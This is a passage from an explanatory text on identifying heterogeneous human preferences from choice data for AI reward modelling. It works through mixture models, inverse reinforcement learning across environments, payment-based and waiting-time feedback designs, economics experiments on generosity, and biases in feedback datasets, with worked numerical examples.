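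Recovering the preference doesn't always recover the utility function. If u represents someone's preferences, so do u/2, u/3 and so on, but this sequence shrinks to zero, which represents indifference between all options. Fixing the scale solves this simple case, but *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that, in general, even a unique utility representation may not be recoverable from finite data. It also shows that when someone chooses between sums of money that depend on uncertain events, data that recover an expected-utility preference also recover the person's beliefs and their utility for money. This holds even if the person makes mistakes, provided they are always more likely to choose the better option by some minimum margin.

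### Too few answers to know each person

Noise makes it risky to treat each person's answers as their preferences. If every rater has a 70% chance of picking A in each comparison and answers ten comparisons, about 15% of them will pick A five times or fewer. A developer who ignored the noise would wrongly conclude that a minority of raters doesn't favour A, although all the raters are alike. With 100 answers each, fewer than one rater in 10,000 would pick A half the time or less.

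A developer can also learn about the group from the links between a few answers, without making individual estimates. Kops and colleagues start from their condition for a single menu, that each type can be matched with a different option. The types' shares can be identified only if such a matching exists, and then they are identified "generically", meaning except in coincidental cases. For example, if two types each order either of two dishes some of the time, the method fails only when both types order the vegan dish equally often. If vegans never order meat and meat-eaters sometimes do, there is only one possible matching, and the coincidence can't happen.

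Observing three choices by each person removes the need to know in advance how often each type orders each dish. The shares of people making each combination of choices form a three-dimensional table, or tensor, and a theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives conditions under which such a table splits into separate types in only one way. In Kops and colleagues' version, each occasion has a value v, the largest number such that any v types can each be matched with a different option. With r types, the three values of v must add up to at least 2r + 2. Each person must also keep the same type throughout, and the choices of people of the same type must be independent across occasions.

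Three comparisons of two responses give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is just enough for two types. Three types need a total of 8, so menus of three options would be enough if every type sometimes chose every option. A developer who has only two-way comparisons can group them, because two comparisons have four possible pairs of answers. Five comparisons grouped as two, two and one give 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which is enough for four types except in coincidental cases.

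### Two types and three answers

Suppose 60% of raters belong to type 1 and choose the first response, A, with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% in three comparisons. The other 40% belong to type 2 and choose A with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%. The developer sees only the last column of this table.

| Answers | Type 1 | Type 2 | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 50.4% | 2.4% | 31.2% |
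| A, A, B | 21.6% | 9.6% | 16.8% |
| A, B, A | 12.6% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| A, B, B | 5.4% | 22.4% | 12.2% |
| B, A, A | 5.6% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| B, A, B | 2.4% | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| B, B, A | 1.4% | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| B, B, B | 0.6% | 33.6% | 13.8% |

Overall, A wins 70%, 60% and 50% of the three comparisons. If a rater's answers were unrelated, 42% would choose A in both of the first two (0.7 × 0.6). In fact 48% do, an excess of 0.06. The other two pairs of comparisons have the same excess. Let π be the share of type 1, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the gaps between the two types' probabilities. The excess for the first two comparisons is then

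π(1 − π)d₁d₂ = 0.06

and the other two have the same form. For all three answers together, the developer scores A as 1 and B as 0, subtracts the average from each score, multiplies a rater's three results and averages over raters. This gives

π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃ = −0.006

Squaring this number and dividing by the product of the three excesses removes the gaps:

(1 − 2π)²/[π(1 − π)] = 0.006²/0.06³ = 1/6

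So π is 0.6 or 0.4. Both values describe the same population with the labels swapped. The excesses give a gap of 0.5 in every comparison, and the minus sign shows that the larger group favours A. In the first comparison, the larger group chooses A with probability 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 90% and the smaller with probability 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 40%.

Two comparisons would not be enough. The answers to the first two would be exactly the same if there were instead two equal groups, one choosing A with probabilities of 90% and 90%, and the other with probabilities of 50% and 30%.

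The calculation depends on the number −0.006, which is so small that it takes about 1,350 raters to reduce its standard error to 0.003, half that magnitude. The two-type model has seven unknowns (one share and six probabilities), and the eight answer patterns provide only seven independent shares. The model can therefore fit many populations that don't consist of two types, and the developer needs at least a fourth comparison to test it properly. If a rater's mood affects all three answers, the method will also misclassify moods as types.

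### Shared structure

If raters differ only in how much weight they give to the same known features, the developer has less to learn about each one. In the logit model of Chidambaram and colleagues, the log odds that a rater chooses one option over another equal the sum of the differences in their features, weighted by that rater's weights. With ten features, the log odds for ten pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent determine the rater's weights. But the developer needs many choices from that rater to estimate these log odds.

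Alternatively, people may share a sense of which items are similar. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) models each item as a point described by d known features. Each person has an ideal point and prefers items closer to it. Everyone measures distance in the same way, but the developer doesn't know how much each feature, or pair of features, counts. The distance measure has d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers, and each person's ideal point adds d more.

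With ten features, there are 55 numbers to estimate for the distance measure and 10 for each person. One person alone would have to answer at least 65 comparisons, while a group of 55 people would need at least 605 in total, or 11 each. There must also be at least 66 items. These minimums assume that each answer gives the exact difference between two items' squared distances, which no real rater could report. For ordinary choices, Canal and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed per person grows roughly as d + d²/K, where d is the number of features and K is the number of people, so the group still shares the comparisons needed to learn the distance measure.

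The choice of pairs matters as well as the number. If all 55 people compared the same 11 pairs, the developer would have 605 answers but could not recover the distance measure, because that requires at least 65 independent pairs across the group. Locating each person's ideal point also requires that person to compare at least ten independent pairs.

Canal and colleagues tried the method on the colour preferences of 48 people, who had each judged every pair of 37 colours in both orders. The features of each colour were lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, a distance measure shared by everyone predicted choices slightly better than a separate measure for each person. With many more pairs, separate measures did better, which suggests that these people did not measure distance in quite the same way. The shared measure depended mostly on lightness.

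The features don't have to be known in advance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) gives every item a few hidden features and every user a smooth function that turns those features into a score. This makes the table of users' scores approximately low-rank, meaning that its columns are close to combinations of a few underlying columns. For 1,000 users and 1,000 items, a table of rank 5 has roughly 10,000 free numbers instead of a million, or about ten per user. The method assumes that each user compares randomly chosen pairs and that no user's sampling rate is vastly higher than another's.

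The zero point of each user's scores is still arbitrary, so Fan and colleagues set every user's average score to zero. The scores therefore can't show whether one user likes the whole set of responses more than another user does.

### Adapting to a new rater

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. The earlier choices are part of the model's input, so it doesn't need retraining for each new person.

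The paper argues that such a system can't adapt correctly to unseen people from binary choices alone, even with unlimited data. This is true of the simplified transformer it analyses, but the cause is the transformer's linear formula rather than a lack of information in the choices. The transformer summarises a person by averaging the feature differences, with a plus or minus sign for each choice, then applies a fixed linear formula. Suppose there is one feature and every pair differs by one unit. A person with a weight of 1 has an average of 0.46, and one with a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96. A linear formula that is right for the first person gives the second a weight of about 2.1. Under the paper's own logit model, the log odds of their choices would give the correct weights, 1 and 4.

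As a remedy, Sun and colleagues add response times. They use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates randomly until it reaches a threshold, and reaches it sooner when one option is much better. The average choice (scored 1 or −1) divided by the average response time is then exactly twice the gap in value, so a linear formula works. The theory takes these averages over many people of the same type who answer the same comparisons, so it assumes that someone has already sorted people into types.

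The paper tests the approach on 42 people who each made 60 to 200 choices between pairs of foods. They knew they would get one food at random from the pair they chose. The researchers set aside a small group of participants as a new type and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the others. The table shows how often the model predicted choices correctly.

| Earlier choices shown | Familiar types, choices only | Familiar types, with response times | New type, choices only | New type, with response times |
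|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.6% | 63.3% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In simulations with 16 earlier choices, adding response times nearly closes the gap between familiar and new types. GPT-2's accuracy rises from 69.4% to 87.5% on a new type and falls from 92.5% to 90.5% on familiar types. The food experiment is easier than adapting to a stranger, because the features are each participant's own ratings of the foods, and the model has to learn only how a new person combines them. The paper acknowledges that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

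### Clustering the raters of Reddit summaries

The Reddit TL;DR dataset contains human judgments of pairs of summaries and records which worker made each one. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) kept the 40 workers who appear in both the dataset's training and test data. These workers made 78,500 training comparisons, an average of about 1,960 each, which is far more than each participant made in the food experiment.

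The study trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model together with an embedding for each worker, a list of numbers meant to represent that worker's preferences. It then divided 21 of the workers into two clusters by their embeddings and trained a reward model for each cluster. A single model for all 21 picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two cluster models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time.

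Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that personalised models fit the workers better. But all three models barely beat guessing, and the paper gives no margins of error. If these workers made an average number of comparisons and the two clusters were of similar size, each cluster's accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the gains could easily be due to chance. A fairer test would also compare the single model with each cluster model on the same workers, because one cluster may be easier to predict.

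The embeddings are also weak evidence of types. In the version with eight numbers per worker, the paper highlights a pair of workers whose similarity is 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 lists of eight random numbers would contain, on average, about one pair at least that similar. The most opposed pair, at −0.88, is more unusual, but random lists would still contain a pair at least that opposed about one time in six. When the study used 16 numbers per worker, it singled out different pairs.

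### Better predictions without the right types

Clustering raters can improve predictions a great deal even when they don't fall into distinct groups. Suppose raters' ideal response lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 words. Each comparison offers a shorter and a longer response, and raters choose the longer one if their ideal is above the midpoint between the two lengths. If the midpoints are also spread evenly, a single model that predicts the majority's choice is right 75% of the time. Splitting the raters at an ideal of 500 words and fitting a model to each half raises this to 87.5%, and splitting them into four groups raises it to 93.8%. A developer might therefore report two or four types in a population that has no natural divisions.

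A model can also predict every choice correctly while misidentifying what a rater values. If longer responses in the data are always more detailed, a rater who likes length and a rater who likes detail make the same choices. The developer could put both raters in one cluster and predict their choices correctly until they see a long response with little detail.

Canal and colleagues therefore give separate guarantees for prediction and recovery. Their method predicts nearly as well as the best model of its kind, even if people don't have ideal points. To show that it recovers the true ideal points and distance measure, they have to assume that these exist, that the analyst knows the formula linking distances to choice probabilities, and that the items vary enough. Accuracy on new choices of the same kind can't confirm those assumptions, though predicting choices from a different kind of menu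 is a harder test.

### One agent in several environments

In inverse reinforcement learning, this problem arises for choices with lasting consequences. An observer watches an agent, such as a driver or a robot's human operator, and tries to infer its reward. The agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the situation it leads to, and the observer can't tell which from behaviour in one environment.

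Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make this precise for agents who choose somewhat randomly, following the logit formula. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, γ the weight on the next period, and λ the amount of randomness. For any function v of the state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v in the next state)

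produces exactly the observed behaviour. There is one free number for each state. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the result also appears in econometric work on dynamic choice by Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

Suppose an agent can stay in its room or move to the other one, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and takes each action half the time. It may be indifferent to everything. Or it may have these rewards:

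| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| In room X | 1 | 2 |
| In room Y | 0 | −1 |

In room X, moving earns 1 more now, but being in room X next period is worth 1 more, so the agent is still indifferent between its two actions. In room Y, moving earns 1 less now and 1 more later.

The same agent can also be observed in a second environment, where it ends up in a random room whatever it does. Its actions there don't affect its future, so an agent with the rewards in the table would choose "move" 73% of the time in room X, while the indifferent agent would still choose it 50% of the time. Choices from the two environments together identify all four rewards up to a constant, although choices from the second alone would not show how rewards in room X compare with those in room Y.

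Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to identify an agent's reward if they differ sufficiently in what actions lead to or in how much the agent discounts the future. This resembles the result for two price schedules, but here the same agent must have the same reward in both environments. The observer must also know how each environment works and how random the agent's choices are. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the estimated reward.

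*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), turns "differ sufficiently" into a condition that an observer can check by computing the rank of a matrix. It also proves that some rewards can't be recovered from any number of environments. For example, if an agent can't affect the weather, it behaves the same whether or not it gets 5 extra units of reward on every sunny day. The observer may not need to know about this bonus to predict behaviour, and Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which an incompletely identified reward still leads to the best behaviour in a new environment.

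The choice of environments can matter more than their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two simple grid worlds. A reward learned in the first works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first. Choosing environments one after another to identify an agent's reward goes back at least to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

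Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by how much they are likely to reveal about the reward. Their method first tries each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly collects a demonstration in the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned an equally transferable reward with as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations that the alternatives needed. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

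If different people give the demonstrations in the two environments, the observer may attribute a difference in their values to the environments. The observer can partly check for this in the two-room example, because the behaviour provides four independent numbers and the reward has only three unknowns once its constant is fixed. Some mixtures of people would fail this check, but others would pass it and lead the observer to infer a reward that none of those people has.

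## Choices that trade a value against a known cost

Raters who compare two responses give up only the response they reject, so their answers don't show how much they would sacrifice to get the one they prefer. Postal customers pay for each additional letter, and because the observer knows the price, the observer can measure utility in money. A developer could also attach a cost to feedback and vary that cost at random.

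The missing unit matters when a developer has to choose between improvements. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method based only on comparisons can always find the model a developer likes best. Suppose one model avoids a dangerous error on a medical prompt, and another has better spelling on a different prompt. One developer cares more about the medical error and a second cares more about the spelling, but both would label the responses to each prompt the same way. A method that uses only the labels must pick the same model for both developers, so it picks the wrong model for one of them.

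### Paying raters to accept the response they like less

Suppose a developer shows raters two responses, A and B, and offers a randomly chosen payment for taking B. A rater for whom A is worth w dollars more than B takes B if the payment is at least w. The share who take B at each payment is therefore the share of raters whose w is no larger than that payment. With 1,000 raters, 200 at each of five levels, the results might be:

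| Payment for taking B | Share who take B |
|---|---|
| $0 | 30% |
| $1 | 45% |
| $2 | 60% |
| $5 | 80% |
| $10 | 95% |

The first row is the 70/30 split. The differences between rows show that 15% of raters prefer A by up to $1, another 15% by $1 to $2, 20% by $2 to $5, and 15% by $5 to $10. The median rater values A at between $1 and $2 more than B. Each share has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

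The average is much less certain. The 5% who refuse $10 might want $11 or $1,000, and the table doesn't show how strongly the first 30% prefer B. The raters who prefer A add at least $1.80 to the average, but the 30% who prefer B would cancel this out if B were worth $6 more to them than A. To find out which response has the higher average value, the developer would also have to pay raters to take A and offer more than $10 to take B.

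Econometricians call a variable like this payment a special regressor. It changes utility by a known amount, is unrelated to people's tastes, and varies widely enough to outweigh any preference. Berry and Haile (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Multinomial Choice Demand Models with Heterogeneous Consumers*, trace the idea to work by Manski, Matzkin and Lewbel.

A wide range of payments also helps distinguish careless raters from those who want more money. If 10% of raters clicked at random, the share taking B would never exceed 95%, so random clicking could also explain the last row. Offering $100 would test this. If the share rose, some raters had wanted more money. If it stayed at 95%, the remaining 5% either click at random or won't take B at any price. With one answer per rater, though, passing moods still look like lasting differences between raters.

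### Preferences over many responses

Payments can distinguish populations that no menu of unpriced responses can. In Fishburn's example, half of Population 1 ranks four responses a, b, c, d and the other half ranks them b, a, d, c. Half of Population 2 ranks them a, b, d, c and the other half b, a, c, d. Suppose every rater values their first choice at $10, their second at $9, their third at $1 and their last at $0. Everyone in Population 1 then values a at $9 more than c. In Population 2, the difference is $10 for half the raters and $8 for the other half. If the developer offers $9.50 for taking c instead of a, everyone in Population 1 accepts, but only half of Population 2 does.

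In general, the developer wants the joint distribution of values, which describes how a rater's liking for one response is related to their liking for others. With three responses, the developer can attach one payment to B and another to C. The share still choosing A is the fraction of raters who prefer it to B by more than the first payment and to C by more than the second. Berry and Haile's full result requires a separately varying quantity of this kind for every option except a baseline. With ten responses, one of them the baseline, five payment levels for each of the other nine give almost two million combinations. Under a weaker condition on the range of variation, the data still identify demand, meaning how choice shares respond to prices and features.

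Describing responses by their features reduces the problem. In a random-coefficients model, a rater's utility is again a weighted sum of known features, plus a leftover liking for each response. Allen and Rehbeck write in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* that earlier results for discrete choices needed either a special regressor with a very wide range or strong assumptions about the leftover likings. Their theorem needs neither, so moderate payments could be enough. But it assumes that raters' weights are unrelated to their leftover likings. This assumption would fail if, for example, the raters who care most about accuracy also liked response A for reasons the features don't capture. The theorem recovers how the weights vary, but not how the leftover likings vary.

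### A feedback task with two waiting-time schedules

This hypothetical task is designed to fit the two-schedule theorem. A rater asks a question and sets a slider for how thorough the answer should be, from 0 to 20 steps, with more thorough answers taking longer to arrive. The developer randomly assigns each rater to one of two schedules. At q steps, the wait grows at a rate of 10 + 2q seconds per step under the gentle schedule and 10 + 6q seconds per step under the steep one. A five-step answer therefore takes 75 seconds under the gentle schedule and 125 under the steep one.

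The design meets most of the theorem's conditions. Random assignment gives both groups the same shared utility function and the same distribution of types, apart from chance differences. The postal data from 2009 and 2012 could not guarantee this. The developer knows both schedules exactly and can make them smooth. Each step adds a longer wait than the one before, so each rater has a single best setting as long as the value of each additional step of thoroughness doesn't rise. Raters choose less thoroughness under the steep schedule, so the two distributions of choices differ, but they still overlap.

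The theorem also requires equal marginal costs at zero. Both schedules meet this requirement because they start at 10 seconds per step. The lowest type must also be on the verge of choosing nothing, which the developer can arrange by making the first step take long enough that some raters leave the slider at zero. Centorrino and colleagues handle such cases by analysing only the people who choose a positive quantity. The developer can check the design by testing whether the same share of raters stays at zero in both groups.

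Suppose the other raters' choices are spread evenly from 0 to 10 steps under the gentle schedule and from 0 to 5 under the steep one. The median choice under the steep schedule is 2.5 steps, where one more step takes 10 seconds longer than under the gentle schedule. Each further comparison halves this difference, so the median rater values a step 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 seconds more than the lowest type does. Across all ranks, types are spread evenly from 0 to 40 seconds, and the shared marginal value at q steps is 10 − 2q seconds. The developer would learn how quickly extra thoroughness loses value for everyone and, separately, how much raters differ in wanting it.

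But no design can make people value their time equally. If a second of waiting costs rater i an amount τᵢ, the rater chooses q so that

u′(q) + ε = τᵢP′(q)

and a type now consists of two numbers, ε and τᵢ. A keen rater in a hurry may choose the same setting as a lukewarm one with time to spare.

The error can be large. Suppose all raters have the same marginal value of thoroughness, 40 − 2q, but value a second of their time at anywhere from 1 to 4. They choose up to 7.5 steps under the gentle schedule and up to 3.75 under the steep one. An analyst who assumed that they all value time equally would conclude that the rater who chooses the most steps values each step at about 26 seconds more than the rater who chooses the fewest. Yet if answers were instant, all of them would choose 20 steps.

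Charging raters money instead of making them wait would leave a similar problem, because a given sum matters more to some raters than to others. Observing each rater under both schedules would help, because impatient raters react more strongly to a longer wait. The developer would then need to link each rater's choices across the schedules and use a model with two-dimensional types.

### Budget experiments on generosity

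Economists have used known costs to measure how much people care about others. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) gave 176 economics students tokens to divide between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. Each made 8 or 11 decisions. Tokens were often worth different amounts to the two students, so giving the other student a dollar cost between 25 cents and $4. The researchers picked one decision at random and paid it out.

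Three simple utility functions imply different choices. A selfish student counts only their own payoff, a second kind wants equal payoffs, and a third wants the largest total. The table shows how many tokens each would give away under three of the budgets, and the average number actually given away.

| Budget | Selfish | Equal payoffs | Largest total | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens, worth 1 point to either student | 0 | 30 | Any number | 14.6 |
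| 40 tokens, worth 1 point if kept and 3 if given | 0 | 10 | 40 | 12.8 |
| 40 tokens, worth 3 points if kept and 1 if given | 0 | 30 | 0 | 8.0 |

Eleven students gave their tokens to whoever got more from them. When tokens were worth the same to both people, as in the first budget, six of the eleven kept everything, so that budget alone would have made them look selfish.

A selfish utility function exactly fitted the choices of 23% of students, a preference for equal payoffs fitted 14%, and a preference for the largest total payoff fitted 6%. When Andreoni and Miller matched every student to the nearest of these functions, the shares were 47%, 30% and 22%. Only 18 students violated the conditions for a consistent utility function, three of them seriously. Someone choosing at random would have violated them at least 78% of the time.

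On an ordinary budget, taking money from the other student always meant keeping more, so envy could look like selfishness. Another kind of menu could distinguish the two. In one session, 34 students saw fixed divisions of tokens and chose how much every token would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Eight of them reduced both payoffs by choosing less than the maximum at least once, mostly when the other student was getting more.

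Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, presented such budgets as graphs and collected enough choices to study each person's preferences separately. They also used three-person budgets, which show how much someone keeps and how they divide the rest between two others. A person who gives away very little may still care which of the others gets more.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, looked for a small number of types among 174 students in Zurich. The students made 117 choices between two divisions of money, and made them again three months later. In some of the choices, the other person had first treated them kindly or unkindly. The analysis found three types without defining them in advance. The types differ in how much they would pay to change the other person's payoff by a dollar.

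| Type | Share | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents to raise it | 19 cents to raise it |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents to raise it | 7 cents to raise it |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | No significant amount | 78 cents to lower it |

The types' preferences were stable over the three months, and most students stayed in the same type. With two or four types instead of three, the estimated preferences changed markedly between sessions. The three-type model predicted behaviour in other games almost as well as separate estimates for each student, although it used 12 preference parameters instead of 640. It made some mistakes, such as predicting that the third type would never repay trust, when these students did so if the cost was moderate.

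Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type, while 23% of Andreoni and Miller's students seemed perfectly selfish. The menus may explain part of the difference. A moderately altruistic person pays at most 15 cents to give someone a dollar, so they would keep everything in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, where giving a dollar always cost at least 25 cents, and at least 33 cents for most students.

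The types also depend on who takes part. Bruhin and colleagues cite a German panel of 3,500 people, about two-thirds of whom disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind, but no such type appeared among the Zurich students.

### Willingness to pay for better responses

Whitfill and Slocum applied pricing to language model feedback by asking five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another. The labelers gave over 25,000 of these judgments and reported that pricing took 6–10% longer than simply choosing a response. If they all overstated their values by the same factor, the ranking of models would not change, because it depends only on relative values.

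In one experiment, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for them to say directly which model they preferred. Training on willingness to pay favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. In a more realistic training run, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted prompts by willingness to pay, training on willingness to pay scored 56.7% and training on comparisons 52.8%. On differences of style, training on willingness to pay did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that prioritizes larger improvements.

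Whitfill and Slocum also report that the stated values were more peaked than a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This is a weak test because the model's logistic noise describes repeated judgments of one pair, while the stated values cover thousands of pairs with different gaps in quality.

The study aims to recover a single preference, the developer's, rather than a distribution of types. It divides each labeler's values by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale, which removes some of the differences between people. If one labeler would pay twice as much as another for every improvement, their scaled values are identical, whether the first cares more or is just richer.

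### Planted moral types in aid allocation

The cost of a choice can fall on someone other than the chooser. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for choices about humanitarian aid, where helping one household means not helping another. In the survey it is designed for, participants face 27 dilemmas in which the budget never covers everyone. They choose whom to help, and can sometimes split the money or refuse all the options. The survey scores each option on seven ethical criteria, and the model estimates how much weight people give each criterion.

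Researchers can't confirm such estimates from real answers because nobody knows the true weights. Nowak therefore simulated a population with eight moral types and tested whether the model could recover them from about 98 million choices. The model ranked the seven criteria correctly. Its eight groups matched the simulated types fairly well, scoring 0.671 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Most errors came from mixing up the types within two pairs.

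The simulation was favourable to the model. The artificial participants chose by a weighted sum of criteria with logit noise, much as the model assumes, and the model had as many groups as there were types. The model assigns people to groups by their background and behaviour, such as country, answering speed and how often they skip questions, rather than by which options they choose. Two participants with the same recorded characteristics therefore get the same weights, however differently they choose. The simulation tied these characteristics to moral type, but the link may be much weaker among real people.

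Nowak has not trained the model on real data. By late August 2026 the survey had 206 responses from 12 people, all from internal testing. The real study will be far smaller than the simulation, and its registered plan is to compare the model with a mixed logit.

### Wealth and values without a price

Some people object to putting a price on certain values. A rater might reject a response that endangers a child no matter how much money is offered, and might find the offer itself offensive. No finite price describes this rater's preference, so an average price that includes them is meaningless.

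One reply is that training makes trade-offs anyway. Whitfill and Slocum found that a model trained on ordinary comparisons improved overall but did worse on 27% of 100 test examples. This shows that a developer can't avoid trade-offs, but not that money is the right way to settle them. A developer could record refusals as a separate answer, as the aid survey does, and treat some of them as limits on what the system may do. The payments would still identify the median strength of preference if fewer than half the raters refused. Choices can't settle how many refusals should count as a veto, because that is a moral question.

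Adding up what raters would pay can also mislead when some are richer than others. Suppose three rich raters would each pay $10 to get response A, and seven poorer ones would each pay $3 to get response B. A has the higher total, $30 to $21. But if a dollar matters half as much to the rich raters as to the poorer ones, B is better, by 21 to 15.

Similar differences appear when language models choose for people. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models pick hotel rooms for users and calculated the implied value of each feature. For example, if a harbour view raises a room's score by 0.6 and each extra HK$100 lowers it by 0.2, the view is worth HK$300. The implied values rose when the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, and fell when the user was a student on a tight budget. An assistant should probably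 consider a user's budget when booking a room, but it is much harder to justify giving the business traveller more influence over how a model treats everyone.

Researchers can reduce the effect of wealth by supplying the budget themselves, as Andreoni and Miller did. Their tokens were worth cash, so a token could still matter less to a richer student. Tokens with no value outside the task would avoid this. But if every rater had the same number of tokens to spend, someone who cared deeply about every prompt would have no more influence than someone who cared only slightly about every prompt.

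## Whether raters and their menus meet the conditions

In the waiting-time task, the developer assigns schedules at random and knows exactly what each rater could choose. Feedback on language models is often less controlled. A user types a question, sees two answers and picks one. What the developer can learn from such choices depends on who saw which menu, whether the same population faced every menu, whether the menu changed what people wanted, and whether the developer knows what people thought they were choosing.

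### Raters who shape their own menus

Comparing menus can separate values from types only if the menus are unrelated to type. The PRISM dataset, as described in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), breaks this condition in two ways. Its 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts, so their tastes influenced the topic. They then rated answers from up to four models, and the highest-rated model wrote every later answer in that conversation, so their tastes also influenced the later options.

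Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than other people and prefer more detailed answers. Suppose half of all raters are experts, and raters judge answers to their own questions. Whatever the question, experts prefer a detailed answer to a plain one 80% of the time, and laypeople do so 30% of the time. If experts write 80% of the technical questions and 20% of the everyday ones, the detailed answer wins 70% of comparisons on technical questions and 40% on everyday ones. A developer would conclude that technical questions call for more detail, although neither group's preference depends on the question. If raters were assigned to questions at random, the detailed answer would win 55% of the time on both kinds.

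Knowing each rater's type doesn't always solve the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on two simulated groups, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, and gave the models each rater's group. In the extreme case, the first group saw only ordinary requests and the second saw only prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. The models then predicted each group's choices on the other group's prompts with just below 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved when the training data included some raters from each group who had seen the other kind of prompt.

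Training a model on earlier feedback can also make menus depend on raters' types. Suppose half the raters want answers of 200 words and half want 600. A personalised system offers the first group 100 or 300 words and the second group 500 or 700. Each group splits evenly between its two options, so a developer who pooled the choices might conclude that nobody cares about length. If everyone saw both menus, 75% would choose 300 words over 100, and 75% would choose 500 over 700. Training on pooled feedback is less harmful because it changes everyone's menu in the same way. But the model may stop producing answers that most raters disliked, and the developer then can't find out who would have chosen them.

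Some developers also use earlier answers to decide which comparison to show next or whom to ask. Liu and colleagues treat this as a problem of experimental design. It can cause bias if the analyst later treats the answers as anonymous votes, but need not if the analyst keeps each rater's full record and models the whole sequence.

Randomisation makes the menus independent of raters' tastes. The developer can collect prompts and responses in a common pool and show each rater a random selection. But raters then judge answers to questions they would never ask and may not understand. As a compromise, each rater could write some prompts and also judge a random sample of other people's. Without randomisation, the developer can check whether recorded traits such as age and country are balanced across menus, but must assume that unrecorded tastes are balanced too.

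Random assignment doesn't help if the responses vary too little. In another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments, the true reward depended on truthfulness and following instructions. A reward model trained on data where the two had a correlation of 0.6 was right on 67.8% of similar pairs, but on only 59.7% of pairs from data where the correlation was negative. To learn how much each feature matters, a developer needs responses that have one feature without the other.

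### Whether the population stays the same

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives a reason not to treat existing feedback datasets as different menus offered to one population. Raters in Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF often preferred the response that validated the user more, while raters in Community Alignment often preferred the less validating one. But Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, and HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who played the part of users. The prompts also differ, so nobody can tell from the datasets alone how much of the contrast comes from the raters' values.

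Time raises the same problem, even with the same raters. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's 1,500 participants back after two years, and the 530 who returned preferred models fine-tuned on the original ratings to a generic model. The old ratings therefore still reflected something these people wanted, but this is limited evidence that preferences are stable. Those who returned may have steadier preferences than the rest, and even their preferences could have shifted a good deal without leading them to prefer the generic model.

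In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some of these changes are momentary slips, but models fitted to a person's separate sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests that some people changed how they decided.

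Asking people questions can change their minds. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about similar choices in which two people changed their view of whether a patient's dependents mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another participant said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then used it as a sign of quality of life.

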